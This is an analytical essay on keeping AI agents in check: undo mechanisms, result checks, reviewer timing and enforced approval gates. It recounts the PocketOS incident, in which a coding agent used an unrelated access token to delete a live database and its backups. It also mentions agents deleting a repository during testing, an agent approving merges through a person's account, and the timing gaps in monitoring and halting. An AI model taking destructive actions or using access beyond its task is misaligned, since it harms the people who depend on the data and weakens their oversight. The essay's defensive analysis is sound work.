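Code is hard to read even for programmers, and many people who give an agent a task aren't programmers. A shop owner who can't read a web page's code can still see that the checkout button has disappeared. Anthropic's paid testers had to judge commands from their text and approved most of the dangerous ones. They would presumably have done better if they had seen the results, because a command that deletes the wrong folder looks much like one that deletes the right folder, but a missing folder is easy to notice.

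Undo also helps with mistakes that nobody foresaw. Zheng and colleagues found that an early check of written conditions stops only the hazards somebody thought to write down, but a backup restores deleted rows whatever the reason for the deletion. Relying on undo also lets harmless actions, usually the great majority, go ahead without a wait or a false refusal. In the cost formula, a quick and complete undo makes the loss from a late catch so small that an early check would reduce it very little.

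Checking afterwards and undoing mistakes both depend on being able to tell from the result that something went wrong. Patil and colleagues say that tasting a cake is probably better than checking its recipe, but concede that for an audit report it might be better to check the process. The customer clean-up is more like the audit report, because the company asked for a shorter table and got one, and the row count doesn't show that 3,000 of the missing customers were still paying.

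### Undoing a database change, a file edit and a message

GoEx is a program that sits between a model and the services it uses. It stores the user's passwords and carries out the model's actions.

An agent's runtime can hold a database transaction open until the user accepts or cancels the result. The database then guarantees that the change can be undone, but runs somewhat more slowly. Patil and colleagues count this as validation after the fact, although the user decides before the change takes effect. The user can therefore judge a real result without the risk of acting first. Much of the case for acting first is thus a case for running actions somewhere private, as Caper does with snapshots and Git4Data does with branches.

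GoEx can also complete the database change immediately and have the model write a second command that reverses it. Other users don't have to wait, but the undo works only if the model wrote that command correctly. GoEx tests both commands in a sealed container on a miniature database, which the model also writes because copying the real one would take too many resources.

This method can undo the customer deletion only if something copies the 41,200 rows first. The model works from the original command and the layout of the tables, neither of which contains the deleted names and addresses. The test might miss this problem because the same model writes the action, the undo and the test data, and can make the same wrong assumption in all three.

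GoEx can use Git to keep earlier versions of files. Git tracks only the folder where it is set up, so GoEx confines the agent to that folder. Alternatively, the model can write an undo command, which GoEx tests by running the original command and then the undo command on a copy of the folder and comparing the contents before and after. For some operations it compares only the file names, so it would miss a file restored with the wrong text.

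A sent message is harder to undo. Slack, a workplace chat service, lets an agent delete a message, but a colleague may already have read it. To undo an action, GoEx looks up the reverse command in a table of known pairs. If the table has no match, the model writes a reverse command and GoEx records whether it worked, so the model should be wrong at most once. One mistake is tolerable when sending a chat message, but not when deleting a live database. Developers who need a guarantee can fill in the table themselves and restrict the model to the actions in it.

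An email can be recalled only for a short time after it is sent, so here GoEx falls back on damage confinement, meaning permissions that limit the possible harm. A user might let an agent read email but not send it, or accept that a pizza may go to the wrong address while denying the agent access to their bank account. GoEx chooses the permissions by searching the user's request for the name of a service, so a request to send a Slack message gives the agent access to Slack and nothing else. This method is crude because a request that mentions the bank only to rule it out might still give access to it, and access to Slack allows harmful messages as well as harmless ones. Even GoEx therefore relies partly on protection that has to be in place before the agent acts.

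Patil and colleagues describe a design but don't measure how often its undo succeeds. Agents seem to use rollback when they have it, as those at the database company Neon did. Some newer systems add compensation, a new action that offsets an old one, such as refunding a payment. Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, cites Atomix and Cordon, two systems from 2026 that bring transactions and compensation to agents' work.

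### Achieved, not achieved or unknown

An agent needs to know whether an action happened before undoing or repeating it. Suppose an agent asks a mail service to send a new customer a welcome message, and the connection drops before the reply arrives. The customer may get two messages if the agent tries again, or none if it doesn't. Wang points out that when two situations look identical to the agent and no next step is safe in both, a better model can guess better but can't guarantee the right choice. The agent needs more evidence or a step that is safe in both situations.

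The check in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* queries the service after an unclear reply. If the intended effect is there, the check returns "true" and the pipeline moves on. If it isn't, the check returns "false" and the pipeline repeats the action. If the evidence is inconclusive, the check returns "unknown" and the pipeline waits, then checks again.

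The "unknown" result is mainly for services that keep several copies of their data and update them at slightly different times. A check that reads a lagging copy one second after a successful write won't find the new data. If the check could return only "yes" or "no", it would return "no", and the agent would send the message again. To return "unknown", the check has to detect that the copy may be out of date, which is difficult when a lagging copy looks exactly like one where the write failed.

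A check that runs after an action must only read data, because the pipeline may need to repeat it several times. If the check changed anything, each repetition could do harm, and the pipeline would need another check to detect that harm. The check must also test the whole intended effect. If it tests only whether an invoice exists, it will approve an invoice with no amount on it.

If the service supports idempotency keys, the pipeline can attach one to a request so that the agent can safely retry without knowing whether the first attempt worked. The key is a label that lets the service recognise a repeated request and act on it only once.

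When the published procedure runs out of attempts, it reports a failure even if the last check returned "unknown". This is a flaw, because a person who reads "failure" may well send the message by hand, which could create the duplicate the check was meant to prevent. Reporting "unknown" in that case would be safer.

A harmful action can also pass a result check. If the check for the clean-up is that no customer in the table last ordered before 2019, it will return "true" even after the agent deletes the 3,000 subscribers. To catch that failure, somebody would have to add a condition about what should still be there, such as a customer record for every current subscription.

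### Trials of result checks

*Verified Tool Calls* reports 300 simulated runs from August 2026, all with Google's Gemini Flash-Lite, a small model. The agent either activated a customer's account and sent one welcome message, or recorded an invoice. The simulation injected lost replies, delayed updates, half-finished writes and conflicts at three rates. At the highest rate, 35% of calls timed out after the request had gone out. Each percentage below comes from 25 runs.

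| Task | Fault rate | Runs with duplicates, retrying without a check | Runs with duplicates, checking first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activate customer | Low | 20% | 0% |
| Activate customer | Medium | 44% | 16% |
| Activate customer | High | 72% | 20% |
| Record invoice | Low | 32% | 0% |
| Record invoice | Medium | 52% | 16% |
| Record invoice | High | 76% | 20% |

The paper calls the reduction significant in every setting, but two of the six p-values are just above the usual 5% threshold (p = 0.0502 and 0.0622, both for customer activation). This matters little because all six results show a reduction. The comparison is a bigger concern because the unchecked agent had instructions to retry without looking and to leave out idempotency keys, while the checked agent had both the check and the keys. Without those instructions, a sensible agent might have looked before retrying.

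A separate set of runs helps isolate the effect of the check. Agents that retried blindly completed about 58% of tasks and produced duplicates in about 42% of runs. With a check and no retries, those figures were about 80% and 20%. Allowing retries after the check gave 72% and 28%, so retrying didn't help and may have hurt.

With the check, the agent completed every customer activation at the highest fault rate, compared with 64% without it. But 20% of the runs completed with the check had duplicate effects, although the task called for exactly one welcome message, so the measure of success evidently did not account for some of the duplicates.

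Wang's study is better controlled. It compared pairs of runs that had the same task, starting state, planned fault and model, and differed only in what the agent could find out or do through its tools. In the test of result checks, the tool sometimes reported success when the action had failed, or failure when it had worked. One run in each pair let the agent query the actual state.

Access to the check cut the rate of false claims about outcomes by 0.278 over 144 pairs (95% confidence interval 0.181 to 0.375), a net reduction of 40 false claims. The rate fell by 0.479 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 0.354 for Qwen 3.7 Plus, but did not change for GPT-5.6 Sol. Wang's records show that GPT-5.6 Sol received the evidence and could use it. It already avoided these false claims without the check because it reported outcomes very cautiously.

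A cautious model can therefore replace part of a result check, at least for honest reporting, but not all of it. If an agent declines to say whether a payment went through, it has made no false claim, but someone still has to check the payment's status.

The check helped more when an action had only partly worked and the tool overstated the result. In those cases, false claims fell by 0.519, but the estimate comes from only 27 pairs and has a wide interval (0.259 to 0.778).

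Wang also tested tools that detect repeated requests and block actions based on outdated information. Over 72 pairs per comparison, duplicates fell by 0.569 and unsafe actions by 0.500. When Wang repeated the test on a real SQLite database, the weaker tools allowed nine duplicates and three unsafe actions, while the stronger tools allowed none.

Wang planted the faults, so these figures measure how much a check helps once something has gone wrong. If one call in a hundred returned a false report, a reduction of 0.278 would mean about three fewer false claims per thousand calls. A quick query could still be worthwhile, because a false report of success keeps people from looking for damage and so lengthens the exposure time.

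### When undo works

Neither trial measured how well people or agents repair damage once they find it. That depends on four conditions.

Undoing an action requires a record of the earlier state. Git keeps every committed version of a file, but a database may have no copy of deleted rows unless somebody made one. The agent must also be unable to change or delete the record. In the junction case, the deleted files reportedly included the Git store that should have restored the others.

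Undoing an action also requires that nobody outside the system has acted on the wrong state. Restoring a subscriber's row doesn't recall a farewell email or bring back a customer who has already signed up with a competitor. Someone must therefore discover the mistake while the record still exists and before outsiders act.

A deletion at PocketOS in April 2026 tested all four. The company makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Crane, describes the deletion in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. On Friday 24 April, the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It found that login details didn't match and decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the hosting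 company Railway.

The agent searched for a way to do this and found an access token in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but it also allowed the agent to delete storage. The agent sent one command, which identified the volume only by a string of letters and numbers. The volume held the live database, and the command deleted the database and its backups in nine seconds.

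Patil and colleagues could cite this case to support their view that results are easier to judge than commands. A reviewer would have had to look up the identifier to learn that the volume was live, whereas Crane knew of the loss almost immediately. The case also shows the harm that acting before review can cause.

At first, Crane could recover only a three-month-old backup. Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume also deletes its backups, and the agent's command had made the ordinary backups look unavailable in Railway's interface. But in Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the company also keeps "disaster backups" at another site, whether or not a customer has set up backups. Abdelwahab reports that Railway recovered the database and that the customer has all its data back. Tom's Hardware also reported a restoration,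 "apparently in full", and Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, dates it to two days after the deletion.

So a record of the earlier state existed where the agent couldn't reach it, but PocketOS had no reason to count on it, because Railway's staff didn't offer it to customers. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, another customer asked for help with a volume deleted on 13 April. A Railway employee replied that a deletion through this route was immediate and permanent. Eleven days after that deletion, PocketOS lost its volume through the same route, and Railway did recover the data.

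The snapshot that saved PocketOS was also a narrow safeguard. In another forum thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had deleted data inside a running database asked for the same rescue. The customer was told that this was a very different situation, because the snapshot guarded against the deletion of a whole volume. The company with the customer table would be in the same position, since its agent deletes rows, not the volume.

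The condition about outsiders was not met at all. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. The payment company Stripe was still billing some newer customers whose accounts no longer existed in the restored database. Recovering Friday's data could correct the records but couldn't undo the disruption people had experienced on Saturday. PocketOS had also put the old backup into service by then, so somebody presumably had to merge the weekend's new bookings with the recovered ones.

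### Exposure time in practice

Only the discovery went well. Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within 10 minutes, but more than 30 hours after the deletion Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. If the recovery took two days, discovery accounted for less than half of one percent of the exposure time, and a faster alarm would have barely shortened it. Mallett describes a 30-hour outage, but may have misread Crane's 30-hour wait for an answer. When Crane wrote, PocketOS's customers were already working again, with large gaps in their data.

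OpenAI has published a much shorter time for a different task, stopping an agent. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, lists stopping within 35 seconds among the safeguards in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026. The stopping system covers models in OpenAI's own research, including agents in training and testing. It doesn't protect a customer's database at a hosting company, so the comparison with PocketOS is only rough.

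According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the 35 seconds start at the decision to stop a job. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the mechanism. The monitoring system sends the job's identifier to a central control system, and the software refuses the job's next request for model output. The delay comes from a cache that briefly stores earlier permissions, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate it.

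Cutting off a model's output prevents its next action but doesn't cancel one already under way. If someone had decided to stop the PocketOS agent the moment it sent its command, a halt 35 seconds later would have come 26 seconds after the deletion finished. Even an instant halt might not have helped, because Railway's system had already received the command and needed nothing more from the model.

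Deciding to halt an agent can also take much longer than halting it. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI's monitoring tools were designed to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff couldn't rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes, they had to pause the run. An agent that acts every ten seconds could take 360 actions in that hour, and three or four more in the final 35 seconds. The newer system can also pause a job without waiting for staff when the risk is high enough, which would save most of the hour in the worst cases.

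A faster undo would have helped PocketOS more than a faster halt. Railway's dashboard gave people 48 hours to cancel a volume's deletion, but the agent used the API, where deletions took effect at once. Railway (2026) announced on 1 May that the 48-hour window now covered both. Abdelwahab adds that the company delays deleting the backups too. With that window in place, Crane could probably have cancelled the deletion within minutes of noticing it, and the rental firms might have had their bookings on Saturday. Harmless deletions still need no approval, so the window requires little beyond two days of storage.

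A two-day recovery window only helps if somebody notices the deletion within two days. If an agent deletes a volume at 4 p.m. on Friday and nobody looks until 9 a.m. on Monday, the window has been closed since Sunday afternoon. A missing live database is hard to overlook for that long, but an archive that the company opens once a month could easily be permanently lost before anyone needs it.

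## Where a reviewer helps in an agent's run

The timing of a review may affect the chance of finding a mistake while it can still be undone. In 2025 and 2026, researchers tested checks at different points in an agent's run, mostly on coding tasks and exam questions. A separate reviewer usually improved the result, but the effect of timing is harder to isolate because most of the experiments changed the reviewer along with the timing.

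### Four places for a check

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, made the broadest comparison. They tested 17 designs for checking an agent's work, using seven coding models from five Chinese companies. The tasks came from Terminal-Bench, where an agent does jobs in a command line, such as setting up a web server, and SWE-bench Verified, where it repairs real bugs in open-source software. Each model was to attempt about 30 tasks from each benchmark three times under every design.

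The 17 designs put the check in one of four places. Opening instructions told the agent to run its finished work and read the output. Reminders repeated this message during the work, after each edit or every few turns. A completion gate sent the agent back to check its own work when it tried to finish. Finally, a critic (a separate model with no memory of the run) could test the result and return its findings to the agent for repair. Qwen3.7-Plus, an inexpensive model, was the critic for all seven agents.

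| Where the check comes | Terminal-Bench gain (points) | Cost | SWE-bench gain (points) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening instructions | 1.2 to 3.3 | 1.03–1.08× | −1.1 to 3.9 | 0.93–0.94× |
| Reminders during work | 3.5 to 5.4 | 0.90–1.12× | −0.3 to 3.6 | 0.85–0.89× |
| Self-check at completion | 0.7 to 6.0 | up to 1.76× | −0.5 to 6.2 | up to 1.56× |
| Separate critic | 5.9 to 9.5 | 1.13–1.25× | 3.9 to 6.6 | 1.00–1.04× |

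With no added check, the agents solved 55.1% of the Terminal-Bench tasks and 70.9% of the SWE-bench tasks. The critic gave the largest gain on both benchmarks and added little to the cost, partly because its output tokens cost less than a quarter as much as those of the most expensive agents. Reminders helped less but were almost free, and on SWE-bench they made the runs cheaper. None of the 17 designs combined reminders with a critic, though that would be an obvious thing to try.

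Many of the smaller gains could be due to chance. Each average is based on roughly 600 runs, so its margin of error is around five points if the runs are independent. Using the same tasks in every condition should narrow that somewhat. Nearly all the designs are also compared with the same set of baseline runs, and if those runs scored low by chance, all of these designs would look better than they are. That could help explain why all 17 designs beat the baseline on Terminal-Bench, including one that only asked the agent to reread its changes. Comparing the designs with one another avoids this problem.

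Zhang and colleagues also asked company staff to compare 18 visual products, such as games and charts, without knowing which had been checked. The staff preferred the critic's versions by a net 13 to 24 percentage points, while the other three positions scored between −3 and +3. Much of the critic's advantage comes from one model, Qwen3.8-Max, which had net preferences of 71 to 92 points. Without it, the advantage falls to roughly 4 to 13 points.

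### Better information or more work

A critic reports specific faults to an agent and also keeps it working. One group of self-check designs only keeps the agent working. When the agent tried to finish, the harness sent a message that an automated check had found the task incomplete, although no such check had taken place.

On SWE-bench, this false rejection helped about as much as the critic did, with average gains of 5.2 points for false-rejection designs and 5.4 for critic designs. The critic's small lead depends on one model, Kimi-K2.7-Code, which gained 14 to 21 points from the critic. Among the other six models, the best false-rejection design gained 6.7 points and the best critic design gained 4.8. On Terminal-Bench, the critic's gain was clearly larger, at 7.7 points against 4.0 for false rejection, so its findings seem to have mattered there.

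In one Terminal-Bench task, a critic's report and a false rejection each led to the same repair. MiniMax-M2.5 had to write a search pattern that finds dates in log lines containing an internet address, but its pattern missed any date that came before the address. In a run with no added check, the agent wrote and ran 39 tests, which all passed, yet it failed the task. In another run, the critic tried a line with the date first and reported the fault. In a third, with no critic, the false rejection led the agent to write more tests until it found the fault itself.

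A false rejection creates more work than a critic does because it reopens every finished run, including the large majority on SWE-bench that were already right. On Terminal-Bench, the agents typically took another 12 to 19 steps before stopping again. A critic can approve good work and end the run, and when it objects, the agent knows where to look.

In a few of the study's other comparisons, only the timing changes. Reminders every few turns did about as well as reminders after each edit (3.8 and 3.5 points on Terminal-Bench, 3.1 and 3.6 on SWE-bench). For two of the self-checks, Zhang and colleagues tried a version that also interrupted the agent once it had used 80% of its time. The earlier check did better in all four comparisons, by 0.7 to 4.4 points.

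The likely reason is that a check near the deadline leaves no time for repairs. In one run, the critic correctly found that a program didn't clean up after a cancelled task, but the agent reached its 45-minute limit before it could fix the fault. Having time for repairs is an advantage of checking early, but it has nothing to do with preventing harm to anyone outside the run.

Adding critics or rounds improved results a little more. On Terminal-Bench, agents solved 62.7% of tasks with one critic and one round of review, at $0.47 per run. Four critics working separately raised this to 65.8% at $0.62, and four successive rounds raised it to 66.1% at $0.77. A second round doesn't always help. It raised Qwen3.7-Max's score from 59.5% to 70.2% but lowered Kimi-K2.7-Code's from 60.7% to 58.3%. In the standard one-round design, if the critic objected, the harness accepted the agent's next version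 without another review, so the critic could delay a bad result but not stop it.

### When checking breaks the work

Without reminders, the agents rarely checked a change before making the next one. On Terminal-Bench, only 6.2% to 13.6% of editing turns, depending on the model, were followed by a recognised checking command before the next edit or the end of the run. This may be reasonable, since a programmer might make five related edits and test them together, and the count misses checks that weren't on the researchers' list. Reminders made checking much more common. The agent ran a recognised check within two turns of 58% to 72% of the after-edit reminders.

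More checking did not always improve the work. In one task, the agent had to set up a server that publishes two versions of a web page whenever it receives new code. Kimi-K2.7-Code reported that it had finished and had tested the whole process. The harness then prompted it to try the work as a real user would. It published test text to both pages, left it there, and failed the task. Without the extra check, the same model put the required text back and passed.

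Qwen3.7-Max made a worse mistake on the same task when it deleted the code repository to prepare for another test. Its opening instructions had told it to test its work. The deletion also removed the script that published new versions. The agent rebuilt what it had deleted, but the final test still failed, while the same model passed without the instructions.

These two cases were selected, so they don't show how often checking does damage. Testing the work the way a customer would use it can have real effects, such as a charge to a real credit card. If the site had been live, visitors would have read Kimi's test text. The agent therefore needs a separate place to test, or has to limit itself to read-only checks. The critic in this study had access to the agent's sandbox but no permission to change the deliverable, and its instructions confined its test files to a temporary folder.

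### Missing checks and ignored evidence

Failed runs also suggest where a reviewer might help. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) sorted the failures in 1,642 records of multi-agent runs into types, using a list called MAST. They attributed 23.5% of the failures to verification. Missing or incomplete checks made up 8.2% of all failures and wrong checks 9.1%, so 17.3% were bad verification in the usual sense. The other 6.2% were runs that ended too early.

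Wrong checks were thus slightly more common than missing or incomplete ones. Cemri and colleagues found that many of the systems' verifiers were superficial, and report a 15.6% gain from giving ChatDev, a simulated software company, a check against the task's overall goal. These 2025 results come from older systems, and the shares may have changed a lot since.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same problem in a forecasting pipeline, which settled on a confident probability although no later stage had verified that the earlier stages' evidence had any substance. Each of the several agents in the sequence could have been a reviewer, but the pipeline's design did not assign any of them that job.

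*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* traces 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems back to the earliest mistake that led to each failure. Half of these mistakes came in the first 18% of the run, and the failure typically became visible only after another two-thirds of the run had passed. A reviewer who waits for the finished work will therefore often find that the agents built most of it on the mistake.

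In 72% of the failed runs, something in the record contradicted the mistake before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but this never led to the mistake being removed. That is partly because the study includes only failures, and a run in which somebody caught and repaired the mistake would probably have succeeded. Claude also did the tracing, so the percentages depend on one model's judgment.

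Still, the evidence that agents ignored suggests that many would benefit from a reviewer whose only job is to look for contradictions. Returning to a saved state would have helped less often. By the study's count, it would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs, but in 56 the mistake was in a plan or policy that the agents would have followed again.

### Reviewing each role's answer

If mistakes start early, a reviewer might do better between steps than at the end. In the planner, executor and critic pipeline that Barrak tested on exam questions, the executor reads the planner's answer before giving its own, so in effect it is the first reviewer and the critic is the second. This table gives the share of answers that each role repaired or spoiled:

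| Model | Executor repaired | Executor spoiled | Critic repaired | Critic spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.27% | 0.25% | 2.66% | 0.25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.01% | 0.25% | 3.04% | 1.90% |
| GPT-4o | 2.28% | 1.33% | 5.20% | 0.89% |

Every model repaired more answers than it spoiled in both roles. Claude repaired three times as many answers in the executor role as in the critic role, which would fit the idea that early review is better, but GPT-4o and Gemini repaired more as critics. The rates are hard to compare because the models had different numbers of wrong answers to repair. Gemini, for instance, often reviewed its own answers, few of which were wrong.

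The choice of reviewer seems to have mattered more than its position in the pipeline. As planner, GPT-4o got 89.0% of the Python questions right, and the final score was the same when it also filled the other two roles. With Claude as executor and Gemini as critic, the final score was 99.2%. GPT-4o reviewing itself also left the score on the logic questions unchanged at 71.4%, although it gained about 18 points on a third set of questions.

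But Gemini also scored 99.2% on the Python questions when it worked alone. A critic that can replace the answer can ignore the earlier work and solve the problem itself, so some of what looks like review is just a stronger model answering the question. Using Gemini in all three roles produced only five more right answers out of 673 than using it once, and Barrak puts the cost of such pipelines at two to three times that of a single model. Unlike these critics, a reviewer of database commands usually has to accept or refuse an action it didn't choose, and multiple-choice questions don't test that.

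### Checks written before the work starts

*Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) describes VeriMAP, a pipeline in which a planner divides the task into steps and writes tests for each one before any step runs. The tests are either short Python programs or written questions for a model. After each step, the pipeline runs the tests, and if any fails, the executor tries again with the error message. After three failed attempts, the planner writes a new plan.

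The table compares VeriMAP with the same kind of pipeline without checks, and with one whose verifier knew only the instructions for the step. GPT-4.1 planned and the smaller GPT-4o mini did the work. The last column shows GPT-4.1 doing the whole task alone with the same tools.

| Test | No check | General check | Planner's checks | GPT-4.1 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about news articles | 67.0% | 77.6% | 78.2% | 68.4% |
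| Short Python functions | 78.9% | 89.0% | 93.9% | 90.2% |
| Hard programming tasks | 28.4% | 28.4% | 40.5% | 36.5% |
| School maths | 57.2% | 87.0% | 93.6% | 91.8% |
| Competition maths | 21.4% | 29.0% | 41.2% | 40.8% |

Checking between steps clearly helped this pipeline, and the planner's tests helped more than a general check. But some of that improvement only made up for accuracy lost by dividing up the work. GPT-4o mini solved 90.0% of the school maths problems on its own, while the pipeline without checks solved 57.2%. In competition maths, the full system barely beat GPT-4.1 working alone.

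On the hard programming tasks, the general check wrongly approved the work in 71.6% of cases. The pipeline solved the other 28.4%, so the check must have approved every wrong answer, which explains why adding it didn't change the score. The planner's tests wrongly approved only 23.0% of the tasks, but they also rejected correct work in 21.6%, which is a lot for a pipeline that solved about 40%.

In competition maths, at least four in five wrong answers passed under either kind of check, so the planner's tests can hardly have raised the score just by being stricter at the end. They may instead have caught mistakes in the middle of the run, and Xu and colleagues suggest that having to write tests also leads to better plans.

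One of the paper's examples shows that a check can miss an error when it lacks the right information. The task is to find a number that never solves a certain equation, whatever value another quantity takes. Both systems first answered 2 and −2, but −2 always solves the equation. The general verifier approved the answer because it was given only the simplified formula from the previous step, which didn't reveal the mistake. VeriMAP's test also used the original equation and found the error. The general verifier was much like the reviewer who sees the deletion command but not the payments table.

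The planner's tests weren't always better than the general check. On the questions about news articles, they scored 10 to 14 points lower when o3 or Claude Sonnet 4 did the planning. It is harder to write a test in advance for whether an answer agrees with several articles than to write a Python test that confirms a function returns a number.

SeqCV, the method in *Can Dependencies Induced by LLM-Agent Workflows Be Trusted?* (Yao, Song and colleagues, 2025), reviews the agent's work even earlier. It pauses after each short stretch of text and checks whether several different models support what the agent has just written. If they do, the agent continues from that text. Otherwise SeqCV discards the text and splits the step into smaller ones. Yao and colleagues report up to 30% higher accuracy than existing agent systems, and more useful output per unit of time than pipelines that run steps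 in parallel, because SeqCV doesn't have to correct the same misunderstanding repeatedly.

"Up to" describes the best case. Agreement between models also doesn't guarantee that a claim is true. If all of them classify a customer without recent orders as inactive, SeqCV will accept that classification even when it is wrong. It will also tend to reject a correct claim that appears in only one model's output.

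Frequent checks delay the steps that follow. *Sherlock* reduces this delay by checking only selected steps and letting later steps start on the unchecked output while the verifier runs. If the check fails, the work done in the meantime may have to be thrown away, so only steps whose effects stay inside the workspace can safely start early.

### The missing experiment on timing

These experiments count solved tasks and don't measure harm, so an agent that deletes the repository gets the same zero as one that leaves a bug unfixed. They also provide little evidence about the order of review and execution in the sense that matters to the company with the customer table. Zhang and colleagues' critic reviews the agent's work after its commands have run, but they have run only in a sandbox, so the critic, like the approver in Caper, judges real results before they reach anyone outside.

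The comparison between the four positions also doesn't isolate timing. The critic comes late in the run, but it is also a different model with a fresh start and its own instructions, and any of these could explain its lead over the reminders. An experiment on timing alone would have to keep the same reviewer and change only when it checks.

A simulated company would make this possible. It would have a customer table, a payments table, a billing program, a mail server and a clock that the researchers control. An agent would do routine maintenance, and the software would save the company's full state each time the agent proposed an action. The researchers could then replay that action from the saved state under different rules, with the same reviewer model and instructions.

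A reviewer who checks an hour after the deletion would normally see which rows had gone, so comparing that review with one done before the deletion would mix the effects of timing and information. The experiment therefore needs four conditions. Before the action takes effect, one reviewer sees only the command, and another also sees its effects on a private copy of the company. After the action takes effect, one reviewer sees only the command, and another also sees what changed. Comparing early and late reviewers who have the same information isolates the effect of timing, and comparing the two reviewers at each moment shows how much the extra information helps.

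The researchers would record how many harmful actions the reviewer caught and how many harmless ones it rejected. They would also add up the damage, such as days of lost service, wrong emails and hours of repair. Every late rejection should trigger the same attempt to undo the action. In the late conditions, the agent has to keep working until the review arrives, since some of the harm from waiting comes from what it builds on the mistake in the meantime. Because the clock is simulated, the researchers could easily vary the delay from a minute to several days.

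The experiment would also test whether reviewers spot mistakes equally well before and after an action. A reviewer might be more lenient towards something already done, but Apache's records couldn't show whether this happens. The actions would be identical in every condition, so only the reviewer's behaviour could differ.

A capable agent may make too few harmful mistakes to study, so the researchers would have to plant some, such as the command that deletes paying subscribers, among many more harmless actions. Distinguishing an 80% detection rate from a 70% rate would normally take about 290 harmful actions per condition, but this study would probably need fewer because every condition replays the same actions.

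## Checks that the pipeline enforces

Even a very accurate reviewer prevents nothing if the agent can act without waiting for the verdict. Developers can instruct the agent to wait, or they can build the pipeline so that it has no choice. An enforced check is hard to skip when it meets five conditions:

- The reviewer is separate from the author.
- A refusal stops the action.
- No other route leads to the same effect.
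- An approval covers one exact action, in the state the reviewer examined.
- The pipeline keeps a record of each verdict and each action.

None of this makes the reviewer accurate. A check can meet all five conditions and still approve the deletion of 3,000 paying subscribers.

### A separate reviewer whose refusal binds

*VReAct* uses "externality" to mean that the verdict must come from a component other than the one that produced the work, and "authority" to mean that the controlling software must enforce a refusal instead of passing it back as advice. The reviewer can be a fixed program, another model, or the same model in a fresh call with limited input.

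Computer security has an older version of this idea. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) recommended locks that need two keys, like those on bank safe-deposit boxes. If different people or programs hold the keys, no single accident, deception or breach of trust can open the lock.

Requiring two parties to sign off doesn't help if one agent can act as both. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026) cites a twelve-week study of a fintech startup that began requiring approval from someone other than the author before each merge. Of the 263 merges that followed, 71 relied solely on an approval that an agent had submitted through the tech lead's account. The tech lead may have been happy with this, but those merges didn't get a second opinion from a person, which the rule was presumably meant to ensure.

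Two older code review tools show why a refusal needs to be binding. Around 2013, Microsoft's developers used an internal tool called CodeFlow to review changes before adding them to the shared code. Many teams had policies about who should sign off, but CodeFlow had no link to version control that would block a change without a sign-off, so a developer who forgot the policy could add the change anyway. Gerrit, which Google's engineers built for Android, held each change out of the shared code until a person or an automated build had verified it and a developer with the necessary rights had approved it.

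The two tools probably led to much the same behaviour on most days, but the difference between them matters when somebody is in a hurry. Microsoft relied on people following team policy. The published data cover only changes that went through CodeFlow, so they don't show how often people skipped it. An agent can read the same policy, but it won't face the same social pressure from colleagues to follow it.

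### Closing the other routes

Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation requires a system to check every access to every object, including during recovery and maintenance, which are easy to forget. Suppose the company's gate inspects every command that deletes customers, but the agent can also restore backups. Restoring last month's backup over the live table removes every customer who has joined since, and the gate doesn't inspect the restore because it isn't a delete command.

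*Who Holds the Pen?* (2026) turns the principle into a definition by calling an action "closed" only if the pipeline controls or denies every available path to an equivalent effect. One objection is that nobody can list every path, and agents have sometimes bypassed checks that their developers relied on. *VReAct* acknowledges a similar weakness in fixed rules, which approve errors they don't cover.

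It helps to list what the agent may do instead of what it may not. Saltzer and Schroeder point out that a mistake in a list of permissions usually blocks something harmless, so somebody soon notices, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets through an action that should have been blocked, perhaps without anyone noticing. The same reasoning counts against Claude Code's default of letting a tool call proceed when a company's own check crashes.

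A company can also deny the agent permission to make the change. If the agent's database account is read-only, a forgotten path that uses that account can't delete anything.

### An executor that holds the only credentials

*Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) proposes this arrangement for cloud services. Agents often have standing credentials, which are passwords or tokens that work at any time and carry broad permissions. An agent with such a token can bypass the company's approval system and send a request straight to the cloud provider. In the proposed design, neither the agent nor the software around it has standing credentials for making changes. Only a separate program, the broker, can take on the roles that allow them. The broker refuses a request and records the refusal if it can't verify the signature on the approval or can't find out whether the approval has been revoked.

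This would have helped PocketOS, whose agent deleted the live database with a token from an unrelated file, but only if somebody had also found and cancelled the old tokens.

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) describes what the executor should check before it acts. The design has a planner, a policy gate, a privileged executor and an independent auditor. Combined with the broker's rule about credentials, it would handle the monthly clean-up roughly as follows:

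1. The author agent, which can only read the database, writes the script and saves it in a staging folder.
2. The gate examines the script and approves it. It also records a digest, a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if anyone edits the file.
3. The executor, which alone holds the password for changing the customer table, checks the approval and computes the digest again. If the two digests differ, it refuses to run the script.
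4. The executor marks the approval as used and runs the script.
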